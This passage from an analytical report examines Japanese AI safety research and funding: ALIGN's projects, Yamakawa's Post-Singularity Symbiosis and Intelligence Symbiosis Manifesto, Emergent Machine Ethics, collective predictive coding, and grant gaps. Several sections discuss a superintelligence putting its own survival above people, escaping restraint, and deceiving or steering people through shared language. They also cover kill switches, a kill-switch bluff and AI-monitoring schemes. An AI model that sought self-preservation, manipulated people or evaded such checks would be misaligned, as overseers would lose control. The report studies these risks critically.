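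ALIGN planned to do this by estimating the coefficient at every training step and looking for sudden changes. Takahashi's slide specifies the "global" learning coefficient. This is puzzling because that number describes the whole landscape and stays the same as a network moves through it. Researchers elsewhere track the local learning coefficient, which describes the area around the network's current settings. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) presents it as a measure of complexity for singular models. Takahashi may have used the word "global" loosely, or the unpublished method may have differed from the usual one.

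The paper was "under review" in June 2024, but it does not seem to have been published since, so no experimental results are available. In a talk a year later, Hayashi explained the theory using diagrams and other groups' findings, but presented no experiment by ALIGN. He noted that even for toy models it is hard to write the error in the form required for an exact calculation, which is one reason researchers estimate the coefficient numerically.

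Others have meanwhile done much the same research. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* reports tracking the local coefficient throughout a transformer language model's training, to test whether changes in the landscape accompany changes in the model's structure and behaviour. The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, a podcast with Jesse Hoogland and Murfet of Timaeus, credits their method with identifying phase changes in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The podcast is describing its own guests' work, but this suggests how far ahead of ALIGN the specialists now are. Money is part of the reason. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) acknowledges support from the US National Science Foundation, the defence research agency DARPA, Amazon and Google, among others.

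The method has limits. Researchers can detect from a jump in the coefficient that something in the network has changed, but they still have to examine the network to learn what. The free-energy formula also describes an ideal Bayesian learner. Developers train real networks by making many small adjustments that reduce the error, and this process need not go through the same stages as Bayesian learning.

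### A stable society of people and AI?

Hayashi and Yamakawa's stability analysis was the most ambitious project on Takahashi's map. They wanted to find out whether a system of people, ordinary AI and superintelligence has any stable states, and under what conditions. A system returns to a stable state after a small disturbance, as a ball returns to the bottom of a bowl. In place of the ball's height, they planned to use variational free energy, which is high when beliefs fit observations badly or are needlessly complicated. They planned to calculate it for the whole society using collective predictive coding, a theory of how groups form shared beliefs through language and other symbols.

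The paper was still in preparation in June 2024, and it does not seem to have come out under that description. Hayashi continued the mathematical work that October in *On the Collective Predictive Coding Hypothesis and the Phase Transition Phenomena* (2024), which treats science as a group of agents who pool their evidence and gradually settle on shared theories.

The closest published work to the stability analysis is a conference paper by Hayashi and Sakamoto (2025), in *From Collective Predictive Coding to Human--AI Synergy*. They describe the group's changing beliefs with a Langevin equation, which physicists use for a particle that slides downhill while being knocked about at random. Shared symbols add another force. In the bowl picture, a common language tilts the surface, and a strong enough tilt could remove one resting place and send the whole group to another. This gives researchers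 a way to study how communication might coordinate people and AI, but it is far from a theorem about superintelligence.

One difficulty is that people and AI systems may not always cooperate, as Hayashi (2025) acknowledged in *A New Mathematical Theory of Communication*. A superintelligence that deceived people could use shared symbols to steer them, and a model in which everyone honestly pools evidence would miss this. Another difficulty is that a society might be very stable even if people had permanently lost all influence, so the analysis would need a separate measure of how well people fare in each stable state. Hayashi was still working on the theory in 2026, when he spoke about its development and about models of collective intelligence at JSAI's conference.

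## Research on living with AI that people cannot control

Hayashi and Yamakawa's stability analysis is part of a wider programme on how people could survive and live well alongside AI they cannot control. Yamakawa, one of ALIGN's directors, proposed a research field on this question, called Post-Singularity Symbiosis, in June 2024. The singularity is a hypothetical point after which AI advances too quickly for people to predict or direct it.

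Yamakawa had gone further in *Life revolution scenario*, a 2023 preprint with Yutaka Matsuo that proposed handing technological leadership to a society of digital life forms. They argued that people would struggle to contain increasingly powerful technology, whereas a digital society could keep life going indefinitely. They withdrew the paper from a journal, and Yamakawa reworked its first half for a conference, this time stressing how the research could help humanity survive. Human survival is the goal of Post-Singularity Symbiosis, but Yamakawa still expects digital minds to end up in charge.

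### Post-Singularity Symbiosis

Yamakawa (2024), in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, considered it highly probable that a superintelligence beyond human control would emerge, because the technology is improving and its development is hard to stop. Applying the idea of instrumental convergence, he also assumed that any superintelligence that lasted would try to preserve its software and the hardware it runs on. Such a system would probably put its own survival ahead of people's interests.

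He did not claim that any of this was certain. Superintelligence might take more than 100 years, humanity might decide to stop, or somebody might find a way to control it. In these cases the research might go unused, but he thought it was prudent to prepare. The field would study how people could adapt and survive while keeping as many of their present values as possible. He divided it into three areas:

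- **Analysing superintelligence.** Researchers would simulate societies of AI agents to see which values develop and what makes such societies unstable. They would also ask what use an AI might have for people. AlphaGo, for example, first learned from records of human games. Yamakawa wanted to estimate when AIs would stop needing people at all.
- **Guiding superintelligence.** This covers encouraging altruism towards all intelligent life, managing the dangerous early period, and improving communication, perhaps through a more interpretable AI modelled on the human brain.
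- **Strengthening humanity.** People might need a new sense of purpose if machines did the work, as well as institutions that did not all fail at once. In the long term, some might live in space.

Yamakawa also drafted ten principles for human survival, such as passing on culture, decentralising society and treating AI as a partner. Most would be good advice in almost any future, so they do little to show what people should do differently if they lose control of AI.

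Some of the other proposals are more specific but conflict with each other. Yamakawa considered building a worldwide switch that would disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or making a superintelligence believe that people had various kill switches. These measures were meant to test superintelligences and make them more resilient to disasters, accidents and attacks, but he warned that they could destroy trust. The bluff is also unlikely to work, because it is described on a public website that a superintelligence could read. Elsewhere he suggested making a superintelligence even more intelligent as soon as possible, partly to prepare for hypothetical threats from extraterrestrials. Doing so would leave people less time to adapt.

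*Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024) added the well-being of AI to the field's aims, and Okamoto considers rights for AI an important part of symbiosis. If AI's well-being and rights matter, kill switches would be morally awkward as well as bad for trust.

### Benevolent convergence

In February 2025 Yamakawa proposed an international organisation, the Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement (NAIA), to act as a point of contact between people and advanced AIs. In *Proposing Human Survival Strategy based on the NAIA Vision*, he also introduced the "benevolent convergence hypothesis", the idea that under certain conditions some advanced AIs may come to value people and other living things. He described the hypothesis as "not proven" and left the conditions for later research.

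Yamakawa considers two reasons why an AI might preserve humanity. One is self-interest, because today's AI systems need people to supply power, maintain buildings and replace hardware. This reason weakens as machines learn to do these jobs. The other is ethics, which might grow stronger as AIs develop morally and as people align them. The danger is that an AI might stop needing people before it starts to care about them. Yamakawa therefore wants to make AI benevolent sooner and to keep people alive until then. He illustrates the argument with curves but offers no data on their height or timing.

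NAIA would keep ordinary safeguards during this transition. Auditors would widen or narrow an AI's permissions based on its behaviour, and diplomats would try to prevent wars, partly because a war that threatened computing infrastructure might give AIs a reason to abandon people. Yamakawa thinks that too little restraint would let rogue AIs multiply, but too much would give a capable AI a reason to escape. As a compromise, he proposes making a few rules non-negotiable, such as a ban on large-scale harm, and letting the rest of an AI's ethics evolve. He acknowledged not yet knowing how to enforce fixed rules on an AI that can revise its own values, which is much the same problem that alignment researchers already face.

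In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, Yamakawa (2025) justified the hypothesis by arguing that if benevolent convergence were impossible, human efforts would be futile. This is a reason to hope that the hypothesis is true, but not evidence for it. The argument is also too strong, because even if no AI became benevolent by itself, people might learn to align one deliberately or decide not to build it. In 2024, Yamakawa had allowed for both a way to control superintelligence and a halt to its development.

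### The manifesto and the dialogues

Yamakawa launched the Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto on 13 June 2025 at Interop Tokyo, a technology trade show. People are invited to sign its single sentence, which states that humanity's "most promising route to a sustainable future" is to let people, AIs and other intelligences live in symbiosis, protect each other's well-being and avert catastrophes. The announcement, *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), contrasts this approach with a Western emphasis on guardrails and alignment, and appeals to a Japanese tradition of welcoming robots as companions. Conjecture made a version of this claim about Japan in 2023, and it remains poorly supported.

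The announcement lists nine early signatories. Six were Japanese, including Shunichi Amari, a pioneer of the mathematics of neural networks; the robotics researcher Tadahiro Taniguchi; a manga artist; and a science fiction writer. The other three were Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville; Mark S. Miller of the software company Agoric; and Evan Miyazono, who runs Atlas Computing.

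Support grew slowly, so Yamakawa held four public discussions between July and December 2025 to find out what was stopping people from signing. In *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, he describes them as a way to help more people sign with confidence. At the first, Hitoshi Matsubara, who has long worked on AI for shogi (Japanese chess), said he had agreed to sign almost by reflex, which he attributed to reading Astro Boy as a child. He argued that a tool can also be a partner. Shogi programs now beat every human player, yet the champion Sota Fujii trains with them and the game is more popular than ever.

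This is a good answer to anyone who thinks tools and partners are incompatible. It has little bearing on AI that people cannot control, because Fujii can turn his computer off.

When someone asked what people could offer AIs, Yamakawa said AIs could model themselves on the robustness that biological societies have developed over a long time. But a superintelligence might learn about that robustness from books and fossils, or from a small number of people, so it would not obviously need all eight billion.

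*The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, by the organisers, lists four reasons for the slow support. Some people expect AI to overtake humanity so suddenly that symbiosis seems unrealistic. Others supposedly hold a Christian view of humans as rulers of the world, work for companies that call AI a tool, or instinctively fear a more intelligent being. Only the first reason is an argument against the manifesto. The other three concern people's backgrounds, jobs and feelings, and would make it easy to overlook a sceptic with a good objection.

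ALIGN set up a permanent group for this work, the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, on 1 January 2026. The chapter's council includes a philosopher of law, a risk sociologist, a neuroscientist and several entrepreneurs. At the launch, Yamakawa invited researchers and donors to join but had not yet formulated the chapter's mission.

### Emergent Machine Ethics

The programme's main technical idea is Emergent Machine Ethics. In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, Vishwanath and Slavkovik distinguish alignment from machine ethics, which tries to build ethical theories into AI. In *Emergent Machine Ethics* (2025), Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues want to study how ethical rules could instead develop through interaction between AIs, people and combinations of the two. They think human supervision will not keep up with AI, fixed values will go out of date, and nobody can fully manage the collective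 behaviour of many advanced agents. These difficulties are real, but they do not prove that control is impossible, and researchers on scalable oversight are working on the supervision problem.

**How ethics might arise.** The team plans to use game theory and simulations of learning agents to find conditions in which cooperative ethics is an evolutionarily stable strategy. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small number of agents who behave differently cannot spread through a population that follows it. Suppose two cooperating AIs score 3 points each, but an AI that exploits a cooperator scores 5. A rare exploiter outscores the cooperators, so exploitation spreads. If the other AIs take 3 points from each exploiter, exploiters end up with only 2 and cooperation is stable.

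But if the victims are people, who cannot impose fines, and the other AIs do not impose fines on their behalf, an AI that exploits people keeps all 5 points. The AIs could therefore have a stable and even admirable code of conduct among themselves that does not protect people. Good evidence for this part of the programme would be a simulation in which AIs continued to treat a weak group well when the group could neither reward nor punish them, when doing so put them at a disadvantage, and when nobody was watching. The researchers would also have to rule out that the AIs were repeating human morality learned from text.

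*Avalon-M1* (2026) trained language models to work together as organisations by rewarding the group's collective result. In games that tested collective action, the models' cooperation still varied with incentives and enforcement. The researchers concluded that lessons from such training may carry over to new settings less easily than people had assumed.

**How intelligences might evaluate one another.** AIs and people would watch each other for ethical lapses, without a central authority. One application is an AI that refuses to help build weapons or write malware. Yamakawa's related idea is an "AI immune system" that would detect harmful AIs and isolate them or shut them down. According to *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, the panel considered it important to respond quickly, for example by shutting a system down within 10 seconds if it used abnormal amounts of computing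 power.

Researchers could test this by hiding misbehaving AIs in a large population and counting how many the others caught and how many innocent AIs they accused. Both counts matter because if one AI in 1,000 misbehaves, and the evaluators catch 99% of offenders but wrongly accuse 1% of the rest, only about 9% of the accused are guilty. The results also depend on whether the evaluators make independent errors. If five independent evaluators each miss 10% of offenders, only one offender in 100,000 will escape all five, but five copies of the same model might all miss the same 10%.

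Kazuya Saginawa, who runs the data science company bitgrit, raised a harder problem on the panel when he asked how to decide what counts as misbehaviour. Yamakawa answered that disputes about facts should shrink as evidence accumulates, but disputes about values need rules that let different value systems coexist. Someone still has to choose those rules, and a society dominated by AIs might choose ones that don't suit people.

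To prepare, people might first give AIs a set of values, using existing methods such as imitation or inferring a person's goals from behaviour. They would explain the reasons for these values and gradually allow the AIs more autonomy. Later, people and AIs would influence each other, with AIs pointing out ethical inconsistencies in human society. To test whether explaining values helps, researchers could train some AIs with explanations and others without, let both groups keep learning from other agents, and see whose original values lasted longer. They would also need to check whether people persuaded by an AI still agreed after hearing the other side, since an AI could change human ethics by manipulation as well as by good argument.

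Most of these tests have yet to be done. Yamakawa and his co-authors call the framework theoretical and say they hope for convergence on cooperative ethics but cannot guarantee it.

### Collective predictive coding

The programme's most developed mathematics comes from Taniguchi, a member of the chapter's council. Predictive coding is a theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. In a lecture, Taniguchi (2025) extended this theory to societies. His hypothesis of collective predictive coding is that a group's language and other symbols act as a shared model of the world, which the members improve together. *System 0/1/2/3* (2025) describes this process as decentralised Bayesian inference, meaning that the group combines its members' evidence even though nobody sees all of it. Hayashi and Yamakawa had planned to use the hypothesis in their stability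 analysis.

The members can do this by playing a naming game, as *On Parallelism in Music and Language* (2025) explains. One player proposes a name for something and the other accepts or rejects it. In a version based on the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method, the speaker draws a name at random in proportion to how strongly they believe it. The listener then accepts with a probability that depends only on what the listener has seen:

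acceptance probability = min(1, P(listener's observation | new name) / P(listener's observation | current name))

Suppose a robot and a person see the same animal from different sides, and both start out thinking it is equally likely to be a wolf or a dog. What the robot sees has a probability of 0.8 if the animal is a wolf and 0.2 if it is a dog. For what the person sees, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6. If each used only what they saw themselves, the robot would be 80% sure the animal is a wolf, and the person would be 33% sure.

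If the person currently says "dog", they accept the robot's proposal of "wolf" half the time (0.3 / 0.6), but if they currently say "wolf", they always accept "dog". The two take turns proposing names, and in the long run their shared name is "wolf" two-thirds of the time. This matches the confidence of someone who had seen the animal from both sides, because the combined evidence favours a wolf by 0.24 to 0.12. Neither player needs access to the other's internal state, so the method could work for minds built very differently. *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025) asks whether it could help people and robots create knowledge together.

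The result depends on both players being honest. If the robot always proposes "wolf" and never accepts "dog", the person has only about a one in 1,000 chance of still saying "dog" after ten proposals. Once the person switches to "wolf", the pair agree completely, but the person's evidence has been lost. At the second dialogue, Hayashi similarly warned that language could implant false beliefs. He also suggested that people could use language to their advantage, by campaigning to change the beliefs of AI groups that nobody could physically shut down. A superintelligence would probably be better at such campaigns than people are.

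*Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026), by researchers from institutions including Kyoto University, ALIGN and the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, applies the theory to alignment. The researchers contrast their approach with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. They see this as one-way control, poorly suited to problems that arise in a whole society, such as polarisation made worse by algorithms that maximise each user's engagement. This is a fair criticism, since someone who rates one answer at a time can't see how millions of answers affect public opinion.

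In symbiotic alignment, people and AIs adapt to each other. Each AI learns from its own rewards and from an extra training term that pushes it to reduce the free energy of the group's shared beliefs. The group can still hold several worldviews. The paper defines this plurality as a stable distribution of beliefs with a peak for each worldview.

However, two hostile camps that never listen to each other can also form a stable distribution with two peaks. The paper responds to this problem by proposing that worldviews coexist through negotiation, with social mechanisms called "gardeners" to build trust. Researchers would therefore need to measure how the camps treat each other as well as the shape of the distribution. The abstract describes a mathematical framework and a research agenda but mentions no experiment. A useful experiment would compare groups that used symbiotic AI systems with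 groups that used ordinary ones, measuring people's trust in each other and the accuracy of their beliefs.

### Does coexistence already require control?

A commenter on the manifesto's announcement objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require solving the alignment problem or the control problem, because otherwise the AI would eventually do something catastrophic. This is the most important objection to the programme. Even in a symbiotic relationship, people can live safely beside a far more powerful AI only if it is unable to harm them badly, which requires control, or does not want to, which requires alignment in a broad sense.

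A defender replied that the manifesto implies spending more on alignment and control, and does not require people and AI to be equal. Yamakawa accepts that people would have little to offer an all-powerful superintelligence. The aim is to find ways for people to keep some symbiosis with AI, or some flourishing, even if control fails. The defender thought this could matter most if a superintelligence were only partly aligned, and that the chance of such a future was not negligible.

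As the defender says, the sentence people sign does not mention equality. But the announcement advocates "equal coexistence with AI" and is presented as a response to attempts at unilateral control, so the critic did not invent the call for equality. The manifesto also calls symbiosis the most promising route, a much stronger claim than calling it a useful backup.

The case for this research as a backup plan is stronger. An AI might have some regard for people but refuse to obey them, or it might leave them alone while taking most of the resources. In either case, people would probably do better if they had already thought about how to negotiate, govern themselves and live without economic power. Nobody knows how likely such futures are, but few researchers study them, so a small amount of work could be worthwhile.

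Hayashi offered another defence at the second dialogue. Drawing on his empowerment paper with Takahashi, since published in the AGI 2025 conference proceedings, he argued that the most intelligent AI would inevitably pursue its own objectives, so symbiosis and an immune system would be indispensable. But the paper does not establish that AI would seek power. If it did, that would also count against symbiosis, because an AI that valued control for its own sake would be a dangerous partner.

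Parts of the programme would be useful even if benevolent convergence is false. Alignment, audits and monitoring do not depend on the hypothesis and would still help during the transition, though other researchers already work on them. AIs that needed people would still have a selfish reason to keep them alive. Stronger institutions would help people cope with weaker AIs and with each other. The immune system is less dependable, because if most AIs did not care about people, the AIs running it might treat human interference as the threat.

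Mutual dependence might substitute for benevolence. Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, compares rule by one superintelligence, competition between a few, and an "ecosystem" of many AIs, people and companies that need each other. Inoue considers the ecosystem the most promising because its collapse would threaten every AI's own goals. It could still fail if its members chose short-term gains, used up shared resources or spread each other's errors. A greater problem is that AIs might depend on each other but not on people, and could then keep the ecosystem stable while leaving people out.

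The programme offers almost nothing against a superintelligence that neither needs nor cares about anyone. Yamakawa comes close to conceding this when he says that human efforts would be futile. The best remaining option would be not to build such a system, or at least to delay building it until someone knows how to align it. The programme would be more convincing if it gave this option more attention.

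### Reception outside Japan

Foreign academics have shown some interest. Okamoto announced a first workshop on Post-Singularity Symbiosis for the March 2025 annual conference of AAAI, an international AI society, in Pennsylvania. In January 2026 Yamakawa and colleagues from the universities of Manchester, Bergen and elsewhere organised a workshop at AAAI's conference in Singapore, with a grant from Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering. It combined emergent ethics with formal verification, which checks mathematically that a system obeys stated rules. Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues report in *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop* that they accepted 11 of 23 submissions after peer review.

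Mizuki Oka of the Artificial Life Institute gave an invited talk at the workshop on alignment through collective predictive coding. The other invited speaker, Elizaveta Tennant, a doctoral researcher at University College London and student researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that machine morality needs formal constraints as well as learning. Inoue's paper, which cites the manifesto, also comes from this workshop. Because Yamakawa helped run the event, the citation is weak evidence of independent influence.

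Similar ideas about symbiosis have appeared abroad. The company Softmax promotes "organic alignment", in which AIs learn to cooperate somewhat as cells do in a body. Yamakawa's team draws on this idea for Emergent Machine Ethics.

Readers of LessWrong have been less receptive. Yamakawa's page on the forum shows a score of 6 for the original proposal, 7 for the manifesto and −2 for the NAIA vision, while popular posts often score over 100. The original proposal's only comment came from Okamoto, a collaborator, and the NAIA post received none. The low scores do not show that the arguments are wrong, and long posts full of new terms and acronyms would score poorly there anyway. But the readers most familiar with existential risk have mostly ignored the programme, so it has had little of the detailed criticism it needs.

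## Who pays for the work

Most of this work is unpaid. The largest grant with a known amount seems to be the first, $72,827 from the LTFF to Conjecture for JAC 2023.

### Grants and sponsors

Conjecture spent the LTFF grant on the event and on travel and accommodation for some guests who would not otherwise have come. The grant comes to about $1,500 for each of the 48 people who attended in person. Bergal and colleagues report that the LTFF paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, so the Tokyo grant was about 0.6% of that total.

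The fund also paid for work similar to AI Safety Tokyo's. It gave $87,000 to someone building a safety community in Canada and $10,000 for a year of gatherings to discuss AI safety. But Rogers started his group when grants were harder to get. The LTFF had raised its standards at the end of 2022 because it had less money available, and it estimated that the new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants it made earlier that year. In July 2023 it had less than $1 million in reserve, about one month's spending.

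Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022. If the share was similar when the fund approved the JAC grant, about $33,000 of that grant came indirectly from Open Philanthropy. In AI Safety Tokyo's 2025 update, Rogers wrote that Open Philanthropy had never funded his group, although the funder's website mentioned it as an example of the work it wanted to fund. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites applications from organisations and individuals for full-time or part-time projects, including groups and events, so AI Safety Tokyo looks eligible. Rogers does not mention applying, so it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy turned the group down.

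He also mentions no grant from the LTFF or from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn. Given Koskinen's account of their budgets, neither AI Safety Tokyo nor ALIGN is likely to have a large current grant. A small or old grant is harder to rule out, because in the LTFF's 2022–23 report alone, 52 grantees had asked the fund not to publish the details.

Companies paid for much of TAIS. Noeon covered presenters' travel and accommodation in 2024. The organisers offered sponsors of the 2025 conference a logo on the website and a short presentation at the start, and AI Safety Tokyo's event page shows a slot for sponsors in the opening half-hour. Entry was free, so the hosts and sponsors must have paid nearly all the costs, but there is no public total.

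Matthew Farr's request for travel money on Manifund, a website where donors choose which charitable projects to fund, gives some idea of travel costs. His request, *Urgent top up funding to present poster*, lists upper estimates of $250 for accommodation, $100 for food and $150 for local travel, insurance and contingencies, plus $200 towards a flight. He already had a travel grant of up to $1,500, so the trip would have cost at most $2,200. If Noeon paid that much for each of a dozen foreign speakers in 2024, it spent about $26,000 on their travel. This is only a guess, but it is far more than a group with almost no budget could have paid.

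### Savings and small donations

Rogers has not published how much of his own money he spent on AI Safety Tokyo's first year. A weekly discussion needs little more than a room, so his largest contribution was probably his time.

ALIGN accepts donations, and donors can earmark them for Yamakawa's new Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter. The chapter's *Donation* page lists two founding supporters but no amounts. They are Yamakawa himself and bitgrit, the data science company whose head joined one of his dialogues. New groups often start with help from their founders and friends, so their support is weak evidence of wider demand.

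A campaign on a crowdfunding site for academics is better evidence that the Japanese public will pay for research of this kind. Two doctoral students, Nishimoto and Takatsuki, asked for ¥1 million and raised ¥1,928,900 (about $12,000) from 238 supporters, an average of about $50 each. They wanted to understand the world as AI sees it, so that people and AI could live together, and wrote about the project for ALIGN. In June 2026 they reported an award from a Nippon Foundation programme, prize money from JSAI for a best paper, and a travel grant from a society for consciousness research.

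Money for such work exists in Japan, at least for students with a clear project. But by Koskinen's estimate of Japanese employment costs, $12,000 would pay for a full-time researcher for about ten weeks.

### Selling a year of past work

In early 2024 Rogers tried to recover some of the value of his unpaid first year by selling an impact certificate, which Manifund compares to equity in a charitable project. Suppose a researcher sells an investor 20% of a project for $1,000 before entering it in a contest. If the entry wins $10,000, the investor gets $2,000 and the researcher gets $8,000. If it wins nothing, the researcher still keeps the investor's $1,000.

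In Rogers's case, the work was already over. He had applied for a grant from the blog Astral Codex Ten and ticked a box to list the project on Manifund as well, "because why not". Anyone who bought a share would be betting that a large funder would later buy it for more.

AI Safety Tokyo's application set a minimum valuation of $60,000 for the year. Rogers based this figure on what other organisers earned. By his account, Open Philanthropy paid organisers of university groups $60,000 to $95,000 a year, and the Centre for Effective Altruism had paid $60,000 to $90,000. He thought his group had done as well as the university groups he knew.

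This price was arguably too low. Rogers guessed that the group had only a 20% chance of doing as well as it did. If five people each spend a year on a new group, at a cost of $60,000 each, and one succeeds, then a funder who pays only for successes must pay $300,000 to make the attempt worthwhile on average. But Rogers said he had made up the 20% figure. Paying him afterwards also couldn't change what had happened in 2023, so the payment would do good mainly by encouraging other people to start groups in the hope of a similar reward. For that to work, they would have to believe that funders would pay again.

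He kept 99% of the certificate, the most that Manifund allowed, so investors could buy only 1%, for $600 at the minimum valuation. To break even, they needed a later funder to value the year's work at $60,000 or more. If they thought the chance of finding a later funder was one in four, that funder would have to value the work at $240,000 for them to break even on average.

Commenters raised three objections:

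- **The price was too high.** Alyssa Riceman thought the work deserved a good amount of retrospective money but didn't expect an investment to pay off. Saul Munn put in $50 and would probably have bought more at a valuation of $20,000 or $5,000.
- **Rogers would be paid twice for finished work.** Munn preferred funders to announce a prize first, so that people could sell shares to raise the money they needed to compete for it. Rogers would instead collect from investors and then, through his 99%, from the later funder.
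- **Funders might pay several people for the same result.** Suppose two organisers run a group that would collapse without either of them. If its year is worth $60,000, each can truthfully claim to have made a $60,000 difference, and a funder who paid both on this basis would spend $120,000. The commenter who raised this, Jason, wanted to pay Rogers only for his own share.

Rogers replied to Jason that every impact market has this problem. If one team invents cheap lab-grown meat while another wins laws that make ordinary meat more expensive, it is hard to say who reduced meat consumption. He is right, but a funder still has to divide the credit somehow. He accepted that the certificate was "not a great fit" for Manifund, since investors could bet only on what a funder would buy, not on whether the project would succeed. He kept 99% to try to limit the double payment. This reduced what he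 could take from investors, but it also left him with nearly all of any later payment.

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, announced that he would fund the certificate up to the minimum. He had heard about the group while visiting in January and admired the dedication that a weekly meeting takes. He was also impressed that Dan Hendrycks and Ryan Kidd were going to TAIS, although the conference took place after the year of work that Rogers was selling. Chen did not know whether any large funder would buy the certificate and wanted to support the work either way, so his bid was partly a gift.

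The project's page later showed no bids, and Rogers's 2025 update mentions no sale to a later funder. If Chen's purchase went through, investors probably paid about $600 in total. The $60,000 was an asking price, and there is no sign that Rogers received close to that much.

An ordinary grant request would probably have been a better choice than a certificate. According to Manifund, 54 grants on the site raised $2.012 million in 2023, an average of about $37,000 each, while 34 certificates raised $45,000, an average of about $1,300.

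### A gap of $2.1 million

In August 2026 Koskinen estimated that Japan's AI safety groups, excluding J-AISI, had a funding gap of about $2.1 million. He noted that he was an interested party because he helps run one of the groups. He spent about 120 hours on the estimates, asked people from other parts of the community to help refine them, and published the spreadsheet.

The "gap" is the difference between each group's expected budget and the budget at which he thinks it would be most effective in 2027. The $2.1 million would fund an ambitious expansion from the equivalent of 2.5 full-time posts to 44, though the groups would stay open without it. The hires would include about 35 researchers and about 10 staff.

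Koskinen's list has many candidates. Shiba AI Lab, a technical research group that has presented work at the machine-learning conferences ICML and ICLR, has about 35 researchers and almost no budget. Another 25 or so people do independent research. AGI Hub pays its one employee $15,000 a year, a quarter of what Koskinen thinks it costs to employ a researcher in Japan.

The totals look slightly too low. Spread over 41.5 extra posts, $2.1 million is about $51,000 each, with nothing left for rooms, computing or events. At Koskinen's own figure of $60,000 per researcher, the money would pay for 35 posts. Some people might start partway through the year or earn less than a typical mid-career researcher, which could explain the difference.

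He estimates that removing the groups' operational bottlenecks would take at least $426,000, but he would probably choose a different plan if that were all he could raise. One reason is that a group's first few employees become more useful as others join them, because every group has fixed work to do before it achieves anything. He also thinks a small sum would be a bad sign for funding after 2027. He says his plan works best with between $1.5 million and $3.2 million.

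A funder might reasonably prefer to start smaller, because going from 2.5 posts to 44 in a year would be difficult for any community, and this one has few experienced managers. If money fell short, Koskinen would first cut two large research grants, because he prefers a range of approaches to one big bet on research. Those grants probably pay for many of the 35 researchers, the most impressive number in his appeal.

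### Why so few people get grants

People close to Koskinen had submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026 by the time he wrote. Only tiny ones, for event venues, had succeeded. He lists five reasons why people fail to get grants or don't apply, starting with the most common:

1. Winning one grant from a Western funder can take 50 to 200 hours in total. A six-month grant pays for roughly 1,000 hours of work, so the search for money could add 5% to 20% to the project.
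2. The odds seem low. People expect to make ten or more applications before anyone shows interest, and they know others who have been disappointed.
3. Many know only of Coefficient Giving and the LTFF. Language and cultural barriers leave some unaware that they could apply abroad at all.
4. Some plans are too vague, especially those of volunteers who want to go full-time but haven't had time to work out the details.
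5. Visa, tax or banking problems prevent some people from receiving foreign grants. Rogers was one of them in 2023.

The LTFF's acceptance rate has fallen. It accepted 37.4% of applications in the period that included JAC 2023. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report that it accepted 159 of 825, or 19.3%, between May 2023 and March 2024.

Even at a 19.3% success rate, ten independent applications would bring at least one success 88% of the time. Twenty to 25 would bring four or five on average, with about a 1% chance of none, so bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the failures around Koskinen. Funders may have become stricter since 2024, some may not have answered yet, or several applications may have shared the same weakness. If vague plans are the main problem, feedback from successful applicants would cost little and could help before any new fund exists.

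The third obstacle is also easy to address. A volunteer could write a short Japanese-language list of funders in an afternoon. Coefficient Giving thinks other donors could probably fill good funding gaps that it has missed, and it names the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Longview Philanthropy as independent sources.

Even successful applicants have had little security. Most research grants in past years covered only 6 to 12 months, and some people decided a company job was safer. This matters a lot for AI Safety Tokyo, whose members are mostly mid-career.

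### One fund for everyone

Koskinen wants a new Japanese nonprofit to apply to foreign funders on behalf of the whole community and pass the money on, a practice called regranting. In his example, 20 people each apply to five funders, making 100 applications. If each person instead applies once to the new fund, and the fund applies to the five funders, the total falls to 25. Each funder also reads one good application instead of 20 hurried ones.

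The number of applications falls by three quarters, but the work would fall by less. Suppose an individual application takes 20 hours, so that the present system takes 2,000 hours. Under the new one, the 20 people would spend 400 hours on their applications, and the fund's five larger applications would take 500 hours if each takes 100. Reading the 20 internal applications would take another 100 hours, if each takes five. The total is 1,000 hours, half as much as before.

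People in Japan may not be filing 100 applications now. Koskinen's circle had filed 20 to 25, about as many as in his example with the fund, so the fund might save little of the time people now spend applying. Its main benefit would be reaching people who have given up on applying.

A stronger reason for a fund in Tokyo is that it would know the Japanese researchers whom Parikh found hard to judge for the LTFF. Foreign funders would then need to judge only the fund. It could pay people in yen, which should solve some of the banking problems, but it could not change anyone's visa terms. Koskinen also wants it to build up a reserve so that people can count on their jobs for longer.

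The same closeness creates a conflict of interest, because the people running the fund would be deciding on money for their friends and perhaps for their own groups. Outside assessors could help with this. A rejection would also matter more, because an applicant would have nowhere else in Japan to apply, and if the five foreign funders turned the fund down, all 20 people would lose funding at once. People should therefore remain free to apply directly to funders abroad.

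Manifund already does more decentralised regranting, giving several people, called regrantors, budgets to spend as they choose. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) cites Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. Three regrantors gave Apollo $335,000 in 2023, and it has since grown from eight staff to about forty. Manifund chose this example as a success story, and Apollo had already raised $2 million elsewhere. Hendrycks and Kidd were also Manifund regrantors in early 2024, and both knew people in Tokyo, so the Japanese groups had at least some access to this kind of money.

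In August 2026 the planned nonprofit had no funding commitments. Koskinen expected its running costs to be under 2% of a $2.1 million budget, or about 6% of a $426,000 one. Both are consistent with roughly $25,000 a year, which leaves little to pay anyone to assess applications carefully.

### Is a researcher in Japan really cheaper?

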